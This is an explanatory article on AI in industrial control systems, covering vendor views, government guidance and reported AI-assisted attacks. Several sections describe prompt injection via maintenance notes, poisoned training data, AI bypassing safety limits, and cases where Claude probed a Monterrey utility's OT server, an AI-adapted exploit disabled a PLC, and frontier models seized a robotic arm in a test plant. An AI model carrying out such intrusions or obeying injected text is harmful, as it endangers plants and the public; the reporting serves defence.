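# What industrial cybersecurity firms and practitioners say about AI in control systems

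## Who is speaking, and why do they treat a plant differently from an office network?

Industrial cybersecurity protects the computers that run physical processes, such as those in power grids, waterworks, pipelines and factories. A few specialist companies and one training institute lead much of the public discussion, and artificial intelligence has become one of their main subjects. They warn plant owners against letting AI models control equipment before anyone can monitor and test the models, they dispute some reports of attacks made with AI, and they sell AI tools themselves. These positions rest on an older belief that a plant needs different protection from an office.

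### A chlorine pump and its controller

Operational technology (OT) means the computers, networks and devices that monitor and run physical processes, as opposed to the information technology (IT) of an office. NIST, the US standards agency, applies the term to heating controls and door-badge readers as well as factory machinery in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). An industrial control system (ICS) is the part of OT that measures an industrial process and issues the commands that change it.

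Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), for example, recommends dosing drinking water with chlorine in proportion to its flow, with feedback to hold a target "residual", the chlorine still present after treatment. Even short lapses can seriously endanger public health, according to NHMRC's *A1.8 Chlorination as an example of a critical control point*.

The plant holds the target with a control loop. A sensor measures the residual and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer. The PLC compares the reading with the target, which engineers call the set point, calculates a correction and sends a command to the dosing pump. The loop then repeats. According to NIST, each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process.

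A simplified version of the rule inside the PLC might be:

chlorine feed = flow × (base dose + K × (target residual − measured residual))

K sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error. Suppose water flows at 100 litres a second, the base dose is 2 milligrams a litre, the target is 1.0, the sensor reads 0.8 and K is 1. The pump then feeds 100 × (2 + 0.2) = 220 milligrams a second, and drops back to 200 once the reading reaches the target. Real controllers often add terms for how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing.

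Operators watch the readings on a screen called the human-machine interface, where they can also change the target. Engineers change the rule from an engineering workstation. Anyone who gains control of either machine can alter the treatment without going near the pump. A false reading can also alter the treatment. If the sensor reports 0.3 when the water holds 1.0, the PLC follows its rule correctly and raises the feed to 270.

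### Why office habits fail

An office IT department replaces its computers every three to five years, installs software patches soon after release and restarts a machine that misbehaves. NIST explains why a plant can't follow the same routine. Operational technology (OT) commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, and may run an operating system that its maker no longer supports. Before patching, the owner has to test the update thoroughly and often has to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. Restarting a controller may interrupt production. Many older devices lack encryption, error logging or even passwords, and don't have enough memory to add them. If the owner installs another company's security software, the equipment vendor may stop providing support.

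Security measures can also make a plant less safe. Locking an account after several wrong passwords makes sense in a bank, but in a control room it could keep an operator from stopping a pump. NIST's rule is that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable".

The OT security company Nozomi Networks says in *AI Just Changed Vulnerability Discovery Forever* that a crash that would mean a reboot in an office could send a turbine spinning out of control in a plant. That is a worst case, because hazardous plants usually have safety systems that bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a threshold. Engineers have traditionally kept these systems separate from the ordinary controls, but NIST notes that some modern designs connect the two.

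Robert M. Lee, who runs the OT security firm Dragos, and Tim Conway of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, put less weight on old equipment and odd protocols. In *The Five ICS Cybersecurity Critical Controls* (2022), they argue that the main difference is purpose, because a company uses IT to manage its business, while OT is the reason it has a business. Attacks therefore differ too. A data thief may need only one computer, but an intruder who wants to cause physical damage usually has to work through several, for instance by taking over an engineering workstation and using it to change the logic in a PLC, which disturbs the equipment the PLC controls. The intruder also has to understand the industrial process.

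Lee and Conway argue that most such attacks need no software flaw, because the plant depends on those same machines being able to command one another. In the chlorine example, raising the target is an ordinary command, so an intruder at the operator's screen could give it even if every available patch were installed. Their argument implies that an AI model's skill at finding software flaws covers only part of what an attacker needs to cause physical damage.

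Isolation used to make up for some of these weaknesses, but plants have since adopted ordinary operating systems, standard networking and remote access, and are now less isolated. In *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*, Eduard Kovacs (2026) of the trade publication SecurityWeek reported on research by the security company Forescout, which found that only 13% of OT network segments, or sections of a network, were fully isolated. OT and medical devices often shared a segment with other business equipment, according to Kovacs. An intruder who reaches an office printer has a shorter path to a PLC on the same segment, even though sharing the segment does not put the PLC on the public internet.

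All these companies profit from the belief that plants need special protection, but NIST, which sells no security products, comes to much the same view. The companies' spending figures deserve more caution. Robert M. Lee, who heads an OT security firm, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in July 2025 that about 95% of cybersecurity spending goes to enterprise IT and about 5% to OT, as reported in SANS Institute's *Defense is Doable*. He has an obvious interest in raising OT's share.

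### Control logic and AI models

Engineers program many PLCs in ladder logic, a notation that resembles an electrical wiring diagram. In a water treatment plant, one rung might stop the pump and sound an alarm if the chlorine tank is empty. With the same inputs and stored values, the program does the same thing every time. An engineer can read and test each rung before the plant uses the program.

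In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* to advise plant owners. It explains that developers usually build randomness into large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, so the same question can bring different answers. The models can also "hallucinate", or produce a plausible falsehood. The agencies concluded that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

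Randomness is probably a smaller problem for engineers than losing rules that a person can read. Developers can turn much of the randomness off, and many of the predictive models used in industry have none, so the same sensor readings produce the same prediction. But a model trained on a river in normal conditions may predict badly after a flood changes the water, and staff may be unable to work out why. CISA lists these two problems as model drift and lack of explainability. Ladder logic can also be wrong, but it is wrong in the same way each time, which makes the mistake easier to find.

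Not all AI is new to plants. The agencies sort its uses by the Purdue Model, a standard scheme that numbers the layers of an industrial company from 0, the sensors and pumps, up to 5, the business network. Predictive models typically work in layers 0 to 3, where they spot failing equipment or advise operators, and some modern PLCs already run small pre-trained ones. Language models typically work in layers 4 and 5, on data that staff have exported from the plant. "AI in OT" can therefore mean a small model that flags an odd vibration in a motor. It can also mean an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps) that has permission to change set points. A warning about the agent may not apply to the vibration model.

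Official guidance is still being updated. NIST began revising its OT guide in January with a *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), and Executive Gov, a news site on US government contracting, reported that the planned changes include advice on AI and machine learning.

### The companies, and how much they overlap

Dragos sells a platform that identifies the devices on industrial networks and watches for intruders. It also sells intelligence on hacking groups and has a team that responds to attacks. Dragos (2026) announced in September that it had bought two other security companies, runZero and NetRise. Claroty, a competitor, says it protects "cyber-physical systems", which include more than factories. In a press release about an analyst's ranking, Claroty (2026) says its products include tools for managing vulnerabilities and controlling who may connect to equipment. Nozomi Networks sells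 monitoring for OT and for internet-connected devices. Mitsubishi Electric, which makes industrial equipment, finished buying the firm in January 2026, though Nozomi Networks (2026) says it still operates independently. Forescout sells software that identifies the devices on a network and limits what they can reach, in offices and hospitals as well as plants.

The SANS Institute sells training. Its industrial branch, the SANS ICS community, consists of instructors, students and the practitioners who meet at its annual summit. *It Was Never Just the Main Stage* (Conway, 2026) reports that researchers from Dragos and Claroty spoke at the 2026 summit, which Conway hosted with Robert M. Lee.

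Dragos and SANS are linked. Robert M. Lee is chief executive and co-founder of Dragos and also a SANS Fellow. He wrote the institute's course on ICS visibility, detection and response, is lead author of its threat intelligence course and co-wrote its introduction to ICS security, according to SANS's *Robert M. Lee*. The two organisations have also published a blog series together.

Rob T. Lee and Robert M. Lee are different people. Rob T. Lee spent more than 25 years at SANS, most recently as its chief AI officer. In November 2026, Dragos (2026) announced that he had joined the company as its first Chief AI Officer, reporting to Robert M. Lee. He urges caution because an AI agent's mistake can be undone in an office network, but "that does not work in a water plant". He also thinks people have to work out the rules for AI in OT first, and gives this as a reason to get involved.

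When Dragos and SANS give the same advice, a reader should count it as roughly one opinion. Agreement from Claroty and Nozomi adds some evidence because they compete with Dragos for customers, but it adds little on whether plants should buy more monitoring, which all three companies sell.

### The Five Critical Controls

Much of the advice these people give about AI leads back to a list that Robert M. Lee and Conway published in October 2022. The SANS Five Critical Controls are:

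1. An ICS incident response plan. Staff decide beforehand how they will keep the process safe, and if possible running, during an attack. The plan should allow for root cause analysis, which means working out afterwards whether an attack, a malfunction or a mistake caused the failure.
2. A defensible architecture. The owner divides the network into segments, puts a buffer zone between office and plant, and limits which machines may send commands to the process.
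3. ICS network monitoring. Tools that understand industrial protocols show which devices are on the network and record the traffic between them. This is what the companies mean by OT visibility.
4. Secure remote access. The owner lists every way in from outside, asks for more than a password where possible, and routes visitors through a machine where staff can watch them.
5. Risk-based vulnerability management. For each flaw, staff decide whether to patch it, limit its effect or watch for someone exploiting it. Dragos' *Five Critical Controls* recommends ranking flaws by their effect on operations ahead of generic severity scores.

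The response plan comes first because it determines what the other four have to deliver. Lee and Conway tell organisations to choose two or three scenarios from real attacks and one built around a consequence they fear, and then to rehearse them in a tabletop exercise. A water company might rehearse a ransomware attack as one of the real cases and, as the feared one, an intruder who raises the chlorine target and silences the alarm. If the staff realise they couldn't tell that the target had changed because no one keeps a record of commands to the PLC, the company has found a gap in its monitoring. Lee and Conway think such gaps are common, because 60% to 95% of the guidance in well-known frameworks concerns prevention, and many organisations put as little as 5% of their resources into detecting, responding to and recovering from attacks.

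The evidence for these five controls is limited. Robert M. Lee told Congress that SANS had analysed every industrial cyberattack that had ever taken place and asked which controls worked. But Lee co-wrote the list, and according to the paper itself there have been few real attacks, so the list is best read as the judgement of two experienced people on a few dozen cases at most. Lee also cited a municipal utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, which installed Dragos's monitoring and then found and removed an intrusion linked to Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government ties to China. The utility had also received intelligence from the FBI, so its success can't be credited to monitoring alone. Claroty's *The SANS Five ICS Cybersecurity Critical Controls* recommends the same list to its own customers, which at least shows that a competitor of Dragos finds it sound.

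Dragos sells products or services for at least four of the five controls. The list is also based on attacks by people, and it appeared a month before the public release of ChatGPT.

### Three different arguments about AI

Discussions of AI in industry often run together three uses of it that call for different evidence.

One is AI that helps run the process, such as a model that recommends or sets the chlorine target. The worry is that, even without an attacker, it could issue a wrong command or one that nobody can explain later. Lee (2026) argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industry is adopting such systems faster than it is learning to monitor its plants.

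Attackers can also use AI to find flaws in a controller or to understand an unfamiliar plant. A water company that bans AI from its control room is no safer from these attacks. A break-in made with AI is also not evidence of whether a model can dose chlorine reliably.

Defenders also use AI. Dragos launched an assistant called EmberAI in June 2026 that answers analysts' questions about devices, flaws and network activity in plain language. The analysts still make the final decision, according to SC Media's *Dragos launches AI assistant for industrial control system cybersecurity* (2026). If such a tool gives a wrong answer, the immediate result is that an analyst wastes time or misses an intruder.

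Whether an AI assistant only defends a plant or can also affect how it runs depends on the permissions the owner grants it. An assistant that only reads network records cannot move a valve, but one that can block suspicious traffic may cut off a genuine command from the PLC to the dosing pump. According to Conway's summary, speakers at the SANS summit wanted people to stay "firmly in control of operational decision-making". Some of the AI in a plant may be outside that control because no one in charge knows about it. Teri Green of Elevate Energy warned the same audience about employees and contractors who put operational data into AI tools that their employer never approved.

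## What do they fear when AI helps run a physical process?

Robert M. Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, doesn't object to most of the AI that plants have used so far. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), he writes that machine learning for forecasting or data analysis carried some risk, but people still made the critical decisions. He sees that changing as early adopters put AI into the control loop, where its output can change equipment directly. Some are discussing or trying AI agents for battery farms, wind farms and mines.

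Lee blames boards, chief executives and investors for how fast companies are buying AI products. He thinks companies would buy the same products more slowly if they weren't called AI. He says the rush shortens testing and leads companies to trust suppliers they barely know. He repeated the argument in September for the Forum's readers.

Shortening the tests does more harm with a learned model than with ladder logic, because an engineer can't check a model rung by rung and has to judge it from trials. Suppose an AI controller makes one decision a minute, and the owner wants 95% confidence that fewer than one decision in 10,000 is dangerous. By a standard statistical rule, the owner needs about 30,000 decisions in a row without a dangerous one, which takes three weeks. If the board cuts the trial to one week and no dangerous decision occurs, the owner can only be 95% confident that the rate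 is below about one in 3,400. The real assurance is weaker in both cases, because conditions are similar from one minute to the next and an engineer learns little from three mild weeks in April about how the model will behave in an August heatwave.

### How many plants have gone this far?

Lee does not say how many plants have AI in the control loop, and the surveys measure AI use more broadly. In Claroty's *The Global State of Operational Security 2026* (2026), 70% of 2,000 business and technology leaders said AI plays some role in their operational environments, and more than one in ten rely on it extensively. Respondents would count towards the 70% whether their AI flags a worn bearing or runs a furnace.

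The SANS Institute has surveyed the more worrying kind of connection, cloud-based AI with "write-back access", meaning permission to send changes to a control system. This was one topic in its *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), which it presented in October with the security vendor OPSWAT.

There are also signs of restraint. Cisco, which sells networking and security equipment, surveyed more than 1,000 industrial decision-makers, and 40% called cybersecurity a top barrier to adopting AI, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity is now the price of admission for industrial AI*. Lee's claim about early adopters is plausible, but there is less evidence for his claim that industry as a whole is racing ahead.

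### Why plants want AI

Lee himself sees "tremendous promise" in AI for efficiency and expects companies that prepare properly to benefit. Predictive maintenance is the easiest use to justify. The December 2025 guidance from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners includes a fictional company that wants 30 days' warning before a generator fails and aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. If the model is wrong, the company might replace a part too early or miss a failure, but the model only reads data and can't damage the generator by itself.

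In Claroty's survey, 48% of respondents said AI had improved efficiency and 46% said it had improved decisions. But 40% said it had brought new cybersecurity, compliance or operational risks, and 33% reported disruption or other difficulties in introducing it. Many respondents evidently saw both benefits and problems. In its press release on the survey, Claroty (2026) doesn't advise them to stop adopting AI, but lists securing its adoption among the jobs that executives must prioritise, alongside stricter control of outside access and better continuity plans.

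Keeping AI out has drawbacks too, because many plants are short of staff. Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, reports that 33% of organisations in a SANS survey are deploying AI or automation to cover staff shortages. Their most common investment is in threat and anomaly detection, so a lot of this AI monitors the plant rather than running it.

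### Lee's two failure scenarios

In the first scenario, an AI supplier disappears. Lee expects a market "reset" in which some AI companies fail or merge, and he asks what a plant would do if a model it relied on became unavailable overnight. He wants owners to check now how their contracts cover data and continued service if the supplier goes bankrupt or another company buys it.

A healthy supplier can also drop a product, so the danger doesn't depend on a crash. Plants already rely heavily on their suppliers. SANS asked industrial security staff what would happen if their main automation vendor vanished tomorrow. Only 10% said they could operate indefinitely, while 58% said they would shut down or be unable to operate within a year, according to Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*. AI could make that time much shorter, because a model on the supplier's servers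 stops when the servers do, whereas a PLC keeps running after its maker goes bankrupt.

In Lee's other scenario, something goes wrong and nobody can find the cause. The plant's operators then can't be sure that a restart is safe or that the fault won't return. Lee argues that many owners already fail at root cause analysis because they don't record what happens on their OT networks, and that AI will add decisions they can't trace.

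Dragos has some evidence for the first half of that argument. Its *Launched* (2026) reports that 30% of the company's incident response cases began with operational problems that the owners couldn't explain. Dragos found adequate network monitoring in only 46% of its assessments. The organisations covered had all hired Dragos, so they may not be typical. The figures also describe plants in general, and don't show that AI has made the problem worse.

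### An illustration: three batteries stop

A hypothetical battery farm has ten banks of batteries, each able to supply 5 megawatts. An AI controller sends every bank a power target once a minute, based on electricity prices, temperatures and charge levels. One evening the farm has promised the grid 40 megawatts, and eight banks are supplying it. At 18:07 three of them drop to zero, and output falls to 25 megawatts.

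A broken sensor, a bad model and an intruder could all produce the same picture on the operator's screen. To tell them apart, staff need timestamped records of the readings the AI received, the targets it issued and the commands that reached the batteries. They also need an independent temperature reading.

| What the records show | Where staff should look first |
|---|---|
| The AI received readings of 60°C, but a separate thermometer showed 25°C | The sensors, or someone altering their readings |
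| The AI received correct readings and ordered zero | The model, including any recent update from the supplier |
| The AI ordered 5 megawatts, but the banks received an order for zero | Another machine or user sending commands |
| The banks received an order for 5 megawatts and supplied nothing | The batteries or their local controllers |

CISA and its partners recommend logging an AI system's inputs and outputs, and giving the AI its own identity in the logs so that staff can tell its actions from a person's. Staff have to start recording before a failure because, as Dragos points out, commands on an industrial network leave no trace unless someone captures the traffic.

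Even with perfect records, if the model is at fault, staff may know that it triggered the shutdown but not why. Researchers are developing tools to explain such decisions, but the agencies say it is an open question whether those tools are good enough for OT.

Meanwhile the operator has to keep the farm safe. The simplest fallback is to switch off the AI and return to ordinary automation, with a fixed rule that shares the load among the healthy banks and stops any bank whose charge falls below 20%. Seven healthy banks can supply only 35 megawatts, so someone also has to warn the grid operator about the five-megawatt shortfall. Each bank should keep its own temperature cut-off that the AI can't change.

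If the central control system has failed as well, staff must go to the banks and set them or shut them down by hand. For that they need local access, written instructions and recent practice. They could do the same if the AI supplier had gone out of business, but the logs might be lost unless the owner had kept a copy.

### Could people take over for two days?

A SANS survey suggests that few plants could run manually for long. Only 15% of respondents could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours, according to *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report from the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, as reported in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026).

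The number comes from SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026), which SANS instructor Jason Christopher presented a week earlier. SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could keep producing safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours without centralised control. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* that another 34% were partially capable and 40% didn't know, so the survey does not show that 85% of plants would fail.

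The question also described the loss of the whole central control system and had nothing to do with AI. Losing that system is much harder to cope with than losing an AI model. The battery farm could carry on under fixed rules without its AI, even if its staff could never run ten banks by hand for two days. The 15% is best read as a sign of how little plants have rehearsed.

Security executives were far more confident in a separate survey. All who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised their office IT, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. But only 14% of the executives reported routine technical testing, and Christopher wrote that "an untested assumption is not a capability." Hinton warns that the two groups answered different questions and that SANS doesn't give the number of executives.

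In the SANS survey, 68% said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at serious risk. AI could make this weakness worse. If a plant replaces a veteran operator with AI, it may run normally on most days, but during a failure there may be nobody left who knows how to run the equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC list the loss of manual skills as a risk of AI, and recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses.

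### Technical risks in the government guidance

Lee writes mainly about suppliers and missing records. The agencies go further into how a model itself can fail:

- **Model drift.** If the battery model learned from new cells, it may promise more energy than ageing cells can deliver.
- **Bypassed safety processes.** A manipulated AI system may get around the measures that keep equipment within safe limits. The battery farm would face this risk if the AI could edit the temperature cut-offs.
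- **Prompt injection.** An attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a maintenance note. An agent with permission to act might follow them. A model that only takes in temperatures and prices has no text to misread.
- **Poisoned data.** Someone corrupts the data that a model learns from, deliberately or by accident. If a sensor reads ten degrees low for months, the model may learn that an overheating battery is normal.

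The agencies also warn about false alarms, which tire operators and can lead to unnecessary shutdowns, and about models that respond too slowly for the process they control.

They group their advice under four principles:

1. Understand AI. Staff learn how it can fail and keep the skills to work without it.
2. Consider whether AI suits the job. The owner checks whether an established tool would do, and asks the supplier where the plant's data goes and whether the product can run without an internet connection.
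3. Set up governance and testing. The owner decides who is responsible for the model, and tries it on separate test equipment before it goes near the live process.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes. Staff monitor the model, set limits on its behaviour and prepare a way to bypass it.

This advice is sound, but some of it is hard to follow. The agencies want owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a "human in the loop", a person who can step in. On the battery farm, an operator who had to approve ten targets a minute would soon approve them without looking. The safety thresholds the agencies suggest are more practical. The AI might adjust each bank freely between 3 and 5 megawatts but need permission to stop more than one bank. That rule would have held up the shutdown at 18:07. The rule also makes the separate cut-offs essential, because a bank that is really overheating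 can't wait for permission.

Testing is another difficulty. Lee wants AI tested as rigorously as any other control system, but the agencies note that current international AI standards mostly suit IT. Owners therefore have no settled OT standard to test against.

Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that only 11.9% of survey respondents had a formal, reviewed map of the AI decisions that could directly affect equipment, safety or continued production. The survey, conducted by Takepoint Research and co-sponsored by Nozomi, was mainly about AI for cybersecurity, and some respondents may have had no such decisions to map. Jonathon Gordon of Takepoint expects the most progress from organisations that give AI no more authority than their controls and evidence can support.

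### AI that nobody approved

In the SANS Institute's summary of her talk, Teri Green, the summit speaker who warned about unapproved tools, blames the compromise of industrial environments on uncontrolled use of AI by engineers, analysts and vendors who handle OT data, rather than on deployed AI models. She bases this on a case in which such use created new risks next to a control system.

In that case, AI got past the network's segmentation through people's ordinary work. An engineer with a faulty pump might paste the PLC program into a public chatbot and ask for help. This opens no connection between the plant and the internet, so a firewall between them has nothing to block. But the engineer has still given an outside company a description of how the plant works, which the agencies regard as highly valuable to attackers. If the engineer then loads the chatbot's corrected program into the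 PLC, AI has changed the control loop even though the engineer's employer never decided to use it there.

The summary names no site and describes no damage, so we can't tell from the case how common the problem is. Green's warning still fills a gap in Lee's, because a board that follows Lee's advice on governing AI projects would overlook AI use that never became a project. Green used the SANS Five Critical Controls to restore visibility in her case. Plant network monitoring alone probably wouldn't have caught the engineer, because the engineer could have copied the program on an office laptop.

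### Would more monitoring solve the problem?

Lee recommends that owners govern AI as strictly as other control systems, monitor their OT networks and plan to operate without AI. Of these, monitoring most clearly requires a product, and his company sells one, the Dragos Platform, which he names in his post on Davos. In a white paper, Dragos also presents the platform as an answer to the needs described there and argues that IT security tools are unsuitable for OT. Lee's advice may still be right, but it needs evidence beyond his own statements.

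In his September article, Lee writes that organisations with comprehensive OT visibility detected and contained ransomware in an average of 5 days, against 42 days across the industry. The figures come from a press release in which Dragos (2026) announced its annual report. In the release, Lee said they proved a direct correlation between mature detection and a successful response.

They could show only a correlation. A company that pays for comprehensive monitoring has probably also segmented its network, trained its staff and rehearsed its response, and any of these could shorten an incident. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* attributes the containment of incidents to network architecture rather than tooling or staffing. It also attributes most failures to detect or investigate intrusions to gaps in visibility. Both can be true, since monitoring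 helps staff find an intruder and segmentation slows the intruder down, and the 5-day average combines the two effects.

The averages may also cover different kinds of incident. A well-monitored plant can catch a small infection within hours that another plant might never notice. Such cases would lower the 5-day average and be missing from the 42-day one. Dragos doesn't say in the press release how many incidents each average is based on. It also describes the 42 days as "dwell time", which usually means the time before anyone detects an intruder, whereas the 5 days include containment.

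One flaw in the comparison works against Dragos, because the industry-wide average of 42 days presumably includes the well-monitored companies, which average 5 days. This makes the gap look smaller. Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026) puts the share of OT networks with visibility at 30%. If those networks also had 30% of the incidents, the average for the rest would be (42 − 0.3 × 5) ÷ 0.7, or about 58 days. The gap could therefore be real and large without monitoring being the main cause. A company with many similar plants could run a fairer test by installing monitoring in a random order, changing nothing else and comparing the results.

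Other vendors' figures have the same weakness. Hinton cites research by the equipment maker Honeywell, which found that among organisations that had an incident, 42% of those with stronger visibility reported downtime of six hours or less, compared with 25% of those with weaker visibility. Claroty's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026), a page about a survey the company helped sponsor, reports that dedicated industrial platforms caught 38% of incidents, more than any other method. A reader can't tell how well these platforms perform without knowing how many respondents own one.

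The argument about root causes doesn't depend on any of these numbers. Nobody can analyse an unrecorded command, and government agencies with no product to sell also tell owners to keep logs. On the battery farm, network monitoring could capture the commands that reached the batteries, but the model's version, inputs and original targets would have to come from the AI system. That system may run on the supplier's servers, so the owner would need a contract that guarantees access to this information.

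## Are AI-driven attacks on industrial systems exaggerated?

Some AI-driven attacks on industrial systems have been exaggerated. Robert M. Lee wants plant owners to worry more about the AI they install, but in April 2026 his company told them not to be so concerned about a widely reported piece of AI-made malware. Evidence from later that year is harder to dismiss, although much of it comes from laboratories.

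### ZionSiphon

On 16 April the security company Darktrace published its analysis of ZionSiphon, malware meant to raise chlorine doses and water pressure at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. Darktrace found a mistake in the code that checks whether a computer is in Israel, which may cause the malware to delete itself instead of attacking, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ZionSiphon Malware Targets Water Infrastructure Systems*.

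Nobody disputed that this version was broken. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that Darktrace thought a repaired version could cause real damage. Jimmy Wylie, a malware analyst at Dragos, thought it would still fail. He writes in Dragos' *ZionSiphon* that the program looks for desalination software under names that don't exist and tries to change chlorine settings in files that don't exist either. To make it work, its author would have to study water treatment and the particular plant, which Wylie calls "easily months of effort", and would probably have to break into the plant first to collect the information.

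A separate analysis, Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon*, reached much the same verdict and gives more detail about the plant. Controllers have no standard location for the chlorine target, so an attacker has to learn where each site stores it. Pumps also have physical limits. In Nozomi's example, a pump is built to dose 10 million US gallons of water a day at 2 parts per million, which takes about 76 kilograms of chlorine. A dose of 1,000 parts per million would take about 38 tonnes a day, which the same pump could not deliver whatever command it received.

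This rules out an extreme overdose better than a moderate one. Engineers size a pump for the busiest hours, so if the flow at night is a third of the peak, a pump running at full speed could give three times the intended dose. The plant then depends on its water-quality sensors, automatic cut-offs and operators, which Nozomi also counts on.

Dragos and Nozomi both suspect that a language model supplied the invented file names. That is a reasonable guess, but a careless person could also have made them up. Alarm usually helps security companies sell, so the two firms are somewhat more credible when they play a threat down, although they also compete with Darktrace.

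Wylie's larger point was that water companies have little time for security and should spend it on groups with a record of real intrusions, such as Volt Typhoon. Dragos counts fewer than ten publicly known malware samples that can threaten industrial control systems, according to CyberScoop's *Dragos*, and doesn't include ZionSiphon.

### The Monterrey water utility

AI helped an attacker in a real intrusion at the water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the attacker, who is still unidentified, broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. The security company Gambit recovered the attacker's files and asked Dragos to study the intrusion at the utility. Dragos published its findings on 6 May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns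 Dragos*.

Dragos examined more than 350 files, most of them AI-written scripts. In *AI in the Breach*, it reports that an attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data. The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment, but while Claude was surveying a utility's office network in January, it found a server that links the office to the plant's monitoring and control systems. Without having been told anything about industrial systems, Claude identified the server's purpose, rated it a valuable target, and tried unsuccessfully to get in. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever reached the control systems.

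Dragos concluded that AI had made the attack faster and had made it easier for an intruder already inside the office network to find OT. It said that current models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities", and that it had not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously, despite what some public discussion suggested.

The first part of this judgment has better support than the second. Claude revised its tools within hours, while Dragos would expect a person to need days or weeks. That comparison is based on Dragos's experience rather than a measurement, but it is believable. The case provides much less evidence about industrial capabilities, because the attack stopped before Claude gained access to a control system.

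Dragos also used the case to argue that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that owners need monitoring as well. It may be right about future models, but prevention worked in Monterrey, where Help Net Security credits the utility's decent passwords with keeping the attacker out of the plant.

The two cases also suggest that a model is more useful to an attacker when it has access to the target's network. ZionSiphon's developer apparently asked a model about a plant that neither had access to, and the model made up the details. In Monterrey, the model had access to the victim's network and identified a real target. Help Net Security argues that Claude thereby supplied the knowledge whose scarcity has kept such attacks rare. That goes too far, because a model can recognise an industrial server on a network without knowing how the pumps behind it behave.

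### Scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

Five US agencies issued a stronger warning on 19 August that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens PLCs in the United States, in sectors including energy, water and food. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) says that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools, and calls the threat active rather than theoretical.

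This goes beyond what Dragos saw in May because AI helped people write tools for the controllers themselves. But it doesn't overturn Dragos's judgment, because the attackers relied on public information, known flaws and PLCs that their owners had left exposed to the internet or poorly protected. The agencies think the attackers were probably gathering information and practising for later disruption. The evidence doesn't show whether the scripts would work against a well-protected plant, or whether the people who wrote them know enough about any one process to control the outcome.

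Benny Czarny, who runs the security vendor OPSWAT, agreed that AI lowers the barrier for attackers but drew an older lesson from the advisory. He told Infosecurity Magazine for *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) that owners should stop giving attackers a path to critical systems. The agencies give similar advice. They tell owners to take PLCs off the internet, and their other advice overlaps heavily with the Five Critical Controls. They also name Claroty, Dragos and Nozomi products as examples of suitable monitoring tools.

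Cybersecurity Dive reported that suspected Iran-linked hackers were already targeting water and wastewater utilities in 12 US states that summer, and that some operators had to suspend water service briefly or deal with sewage floods. Forescout notes that attacks on exposed PLCs don't require a sophisticated exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw). AI could help more people carry out such attacks, but a plant that leaves its controllers exposed is in danger even without it.

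### Three tests in the autumn

On 1 September Forescout published an experiment on the harder kind of attack. Its researchers already had an exploit for one model of PLC and asked Claude to adapt it to a similar model. Claude succeeded, but it needed a great deal of help from the researchers, who had to steer it away from false leads and point it to the relevant part of the software. The last stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model fees. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI.

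Once the exploit worked, Claude produced two working variations within 12 minutes. The researchers then asked it to make the exploit more capable, and one of its attempts permanently disabled the PLC.

The experiment covered only one exploit and one target. The researchers also started with a working example and had the device on their bench, and an attacker might have neither. But Forescout used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 when stronger models were already finding software flaws at scale, so its figures for money and expert time are probably out of date.

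In October the consulting firm Booz Allen reported that AI models had acted much more independently. It built an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant in Virginia, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm, and had frontier models (the most capable general AI models of the time) attack it. The models met all eight objectives, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. They had information about the network's boundaries but no engineering documents or OT guidance. One run went from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the last test a model found the robotic arm, took control and moved it.

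The result weakens any claim that unfamiliar equipment will delay AI for long. Models recovered from dead ends, and one correctly identified a device as critical to safety. They mostly used the equipment's own functions and default passwords, which fits Dragos's view that AI speeds up familiar attacks. Defenders may still be worried if a familiar attack now takes 16 minutes.

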